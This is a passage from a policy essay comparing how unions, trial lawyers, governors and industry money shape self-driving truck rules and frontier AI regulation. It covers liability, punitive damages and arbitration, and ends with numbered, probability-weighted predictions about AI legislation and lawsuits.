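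Arbitration matters in both fields because users can agree to it by clicking to accept an app's terms, and Congress has not settled the issue in either. In 2022, Congress did end forced arbitration for sexual harassment and assault claims, a precedent that Domnick cited.

Governors have also resisted legislatures over AI. In August 2024 Newsom's officials published draft truck rules one day after the legislature passed the human-operator bill, and Teamsters (2024) accused him of putting corporate profit ahead of good jobs. A month later Newsom vetoed both the truck bill and SB 1047, then accepted softer rules on each subject. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The president also opposes stricter state AI rules, but he goes further than Newsom and Hochul, who don't want Washington to override the laws they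 signed.

### Where it breaks down

AI harms have no measure comparable to crashes per mile. Outsiders can compare Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same city, which is how they know that unions' safety claims about its cars are weak. At the world's suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000, a chatbot with 500 million users would have about 45,000 users die by suicide in an ordinary year, even if it had no effect on any of them. Finding out whether it raised or lowered that number would require a comparison group that nobody has. There is no rate at all for catastrophes. If the chance of an AI disaster had been 50% every year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, there would still have been a 6% chance of four years without one. The real risk was surely much lower, but the lack of disasters so far is only weak evidence of that. Interested groups on each side can therefore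 make claims about frontier AI that no one will soon be able to refute.

Some AI harms could also be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and the threat of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to spend the money. The railway responsible for the train at Lac-Mégantic had C$25 million of liability insurance and went bankrupt about a month after the disaster, and other companies provided most of the victims' compensation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) called liability one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, which may be true of harms a company can pay for without going bankrupt.

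In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, but which could easily have been a disaster, juries should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The company would then pay for near misses while it still had money. Punitive damages would matter far more for AI than for trucks, and a cap on them would be correspondingly more harmful. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Insurance requirements, audits and a power to block a model's release avoid that problem, but they rely on regulators, whom AAJ regards as necessary though unreliable.

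The jobs at risk are also spread across many more occupations. Truck drivers share one occupation and are represented by a few unions, whereas AI could affect accountants, programmers, translators, customer service workers and many others. Shuler has called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. By Olson's reasoning, occupations that are already organised should win protection first, even if others are in more danger. The record so far fits that prediction. Actors have their law on digital copies, and dockworkers have a contract that keeps AI out of clerical jobs. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with support from the state's social workers' association. That ban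 is perhaps the closest thing yet to a human-operator law outside transport.

Trial lawyers' interests also differ, because safer cars would take away their main source of work, whereas chatbots eliminate few existing claims and create new ones. Lawyers therefore have a financial reason to keep frontier AI subject to lawsuits, but not to delay it. Domnick even expected AI to help plaintiffs' lawyers search the documents that large companies overwhelm them with.

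The AI industry spends far more on politics than the self-driving companies do. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That is more than twice what Uber and California's trial lawyers together spent on television in their fight over fees. But the AI companies are divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, while unions and trial lawyers have no such ally among the robotaxi companies.

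### Predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments, and each prediction could turn out to be wrong in a way that people can check.

1. If Congress overrides state frontier AI laws before the end of 2028, it will expressly preserve common-law injury suits (about 85%). A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes and therefore Democrats, who listen to AAJ, and the Great American AI Act already preserved these suits. A law that left them out, or let only the government enforce a duty of care while displacing state duties, would show that AAJ is weaker on AI than it was on cars.

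2. The first federal limit on forced arbitration written for AI will protect only children (about 75%). Congress has tended to make exceptions for particular groups, such as car dealers and victims of sexual assault. The AI LEAD Act, which covers everyone, would refute this if it passed first.

3. In the 2027 state legislative sessions, unions will sponsor more bills on firing, surveillance and staffing than on catastrophic risk (about 95%). At least one governor will veto a bill requiring a person to make or review an AI system's decisions at work (about 70%). If unions instead put their money behind audits of frontier models, their interest in AI safety would be broader than their record suggests.

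4. The first jury verdict above $100 million against an AI developer for a personal injury will concern a chatbot and one user or family, rather than a large-scale disaster (about 85%). Within two years of it, legislators in at least one state will introduce a liability limit specific to AI (about 80%), as Florida legislators did for driver-assistance systems after the verdict against Tesla.

5. A judge will dismiss the subscribers' antitrust suit, or the plaintiffs will drop it, before any trial (about 85%). If the judge instead lets them search the companies' internal messages, AI executives will probably become much quieter about slowing down together.
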